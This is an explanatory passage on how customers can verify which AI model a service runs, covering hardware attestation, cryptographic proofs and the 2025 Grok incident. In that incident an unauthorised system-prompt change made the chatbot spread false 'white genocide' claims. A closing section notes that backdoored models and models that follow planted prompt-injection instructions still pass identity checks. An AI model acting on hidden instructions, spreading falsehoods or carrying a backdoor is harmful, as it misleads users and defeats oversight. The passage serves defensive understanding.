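Attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which software and model a server is running. The server runs the model in a protected part of its processors, which the provider's other software can't alter. The hardware calculates hashes of the software and weights as they load, then signs the hashes with a key built into the chip. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected values. The customer's encrypted connection must also end inside the protected part. Otherwise, the provider could send a statement from one server and answer requests from another.

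Cai and colleagues tested this protection on a small Llama model running on a single NVIDIA processor. It reduced tokens per second by 15% when the server handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to how a busy service works. The main obstacle is that providers have to offer the protection. Customers also need to know which hashes to expect. They can calculate the hash of an open model's weights themselves, but for a closed model they have to trust the developer.

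A provider can also use a cryptographic proof to show which model it ran, without the customer having to trust a chip. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash and fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed weights produced that answer, which the customer can check without seeing the weights. Generating these proofs takes a lot of computing. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by MobileNet, a small image-recognition model. Faster methods may exist now, but in 2025 Cai and colleagues still described the overhead for large language models as substantial.

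| Method | What a successful check proves | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting and other tests of answers | The tested answers resemble those of the advertised model | From under a cent to about $1 per audit | The service treats test questions differently, mixes models or uses a very similar one |
| Attestation | A particular server loaded particular software and weights | A small loss of speed, plus suitable hardware | Someone compromises the hardware, or the customer has the wrong hashes |
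| Cryptographic proof | Particular weights produced a particular answer | Far too slow for large models in the published figures | The commitment is to the wrong weights, or the proof leaves out part of the service |

The statistical methods give the weakest evidence, but they are the only ones a customer can use on an uncooperative reseller. Attestation seems the most practical of the stronger methods. An honest company could use it to prove what it runs, and customers could reasonably become suspicious of competitors that refuse to offer it.

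### Hidden instructions

A service can run the advertised model and still change its behaviour through the system prompt. For several hours in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok made false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. As heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports, users noticed because the claims appeared in answers to unrelated questions.

xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt early on 14 May. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, the person had bypassed the company's normal review, and xAI didn't say who it was. The weights didn't need to change, so a hash of the model file would still have matched. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored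 certain sources.

xAI promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Publication lets outsiders object to a bad prompt, but they can't tell whether the service is actually using the published version. Attestation could in principle settle this if the signed statement also covered the system prompt.

Customers can also detect changes over time by comparing a service's answers with its earlier ones, as Gao and colleagues suggest. Miao and colleagues' test would suit this well, because its sensitivity to system prompts helps it detect hidden changes. But it couldn't tell a new prompt from a new model or an ordinary update. It might also miss a prompt that affects only one political subject, since such a prompt may not change how the model picks a colour. The Grok change was easy to notice because it came up in answers to unrelated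 questions. A prompt that slightly favoured one company in product recommendations could go unnoticed for much longer.

### Genuine models can still be unsafe

Even a perfect identity check doesn't show that a model is safe. A model with a backdoor can carry a valid signature, and an attested server will correctly report that it is running those weights. A statistical comparison will also show no difference, because the trusted copy has the same backdoor as the service. Finding the backdoor requires separate methods for examining the model's weights and behaviour.

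Verifying a model's identity does not show that it resists prompt injection. A genuine model may follow a planted instruction, and a cryptographic proof would then confirm that the right weights produced the harmful answer. Customers who know which model they are using can look up published prompt injection tests of it, but the results apply only if the service also uses the settings and safeguards from those tests.
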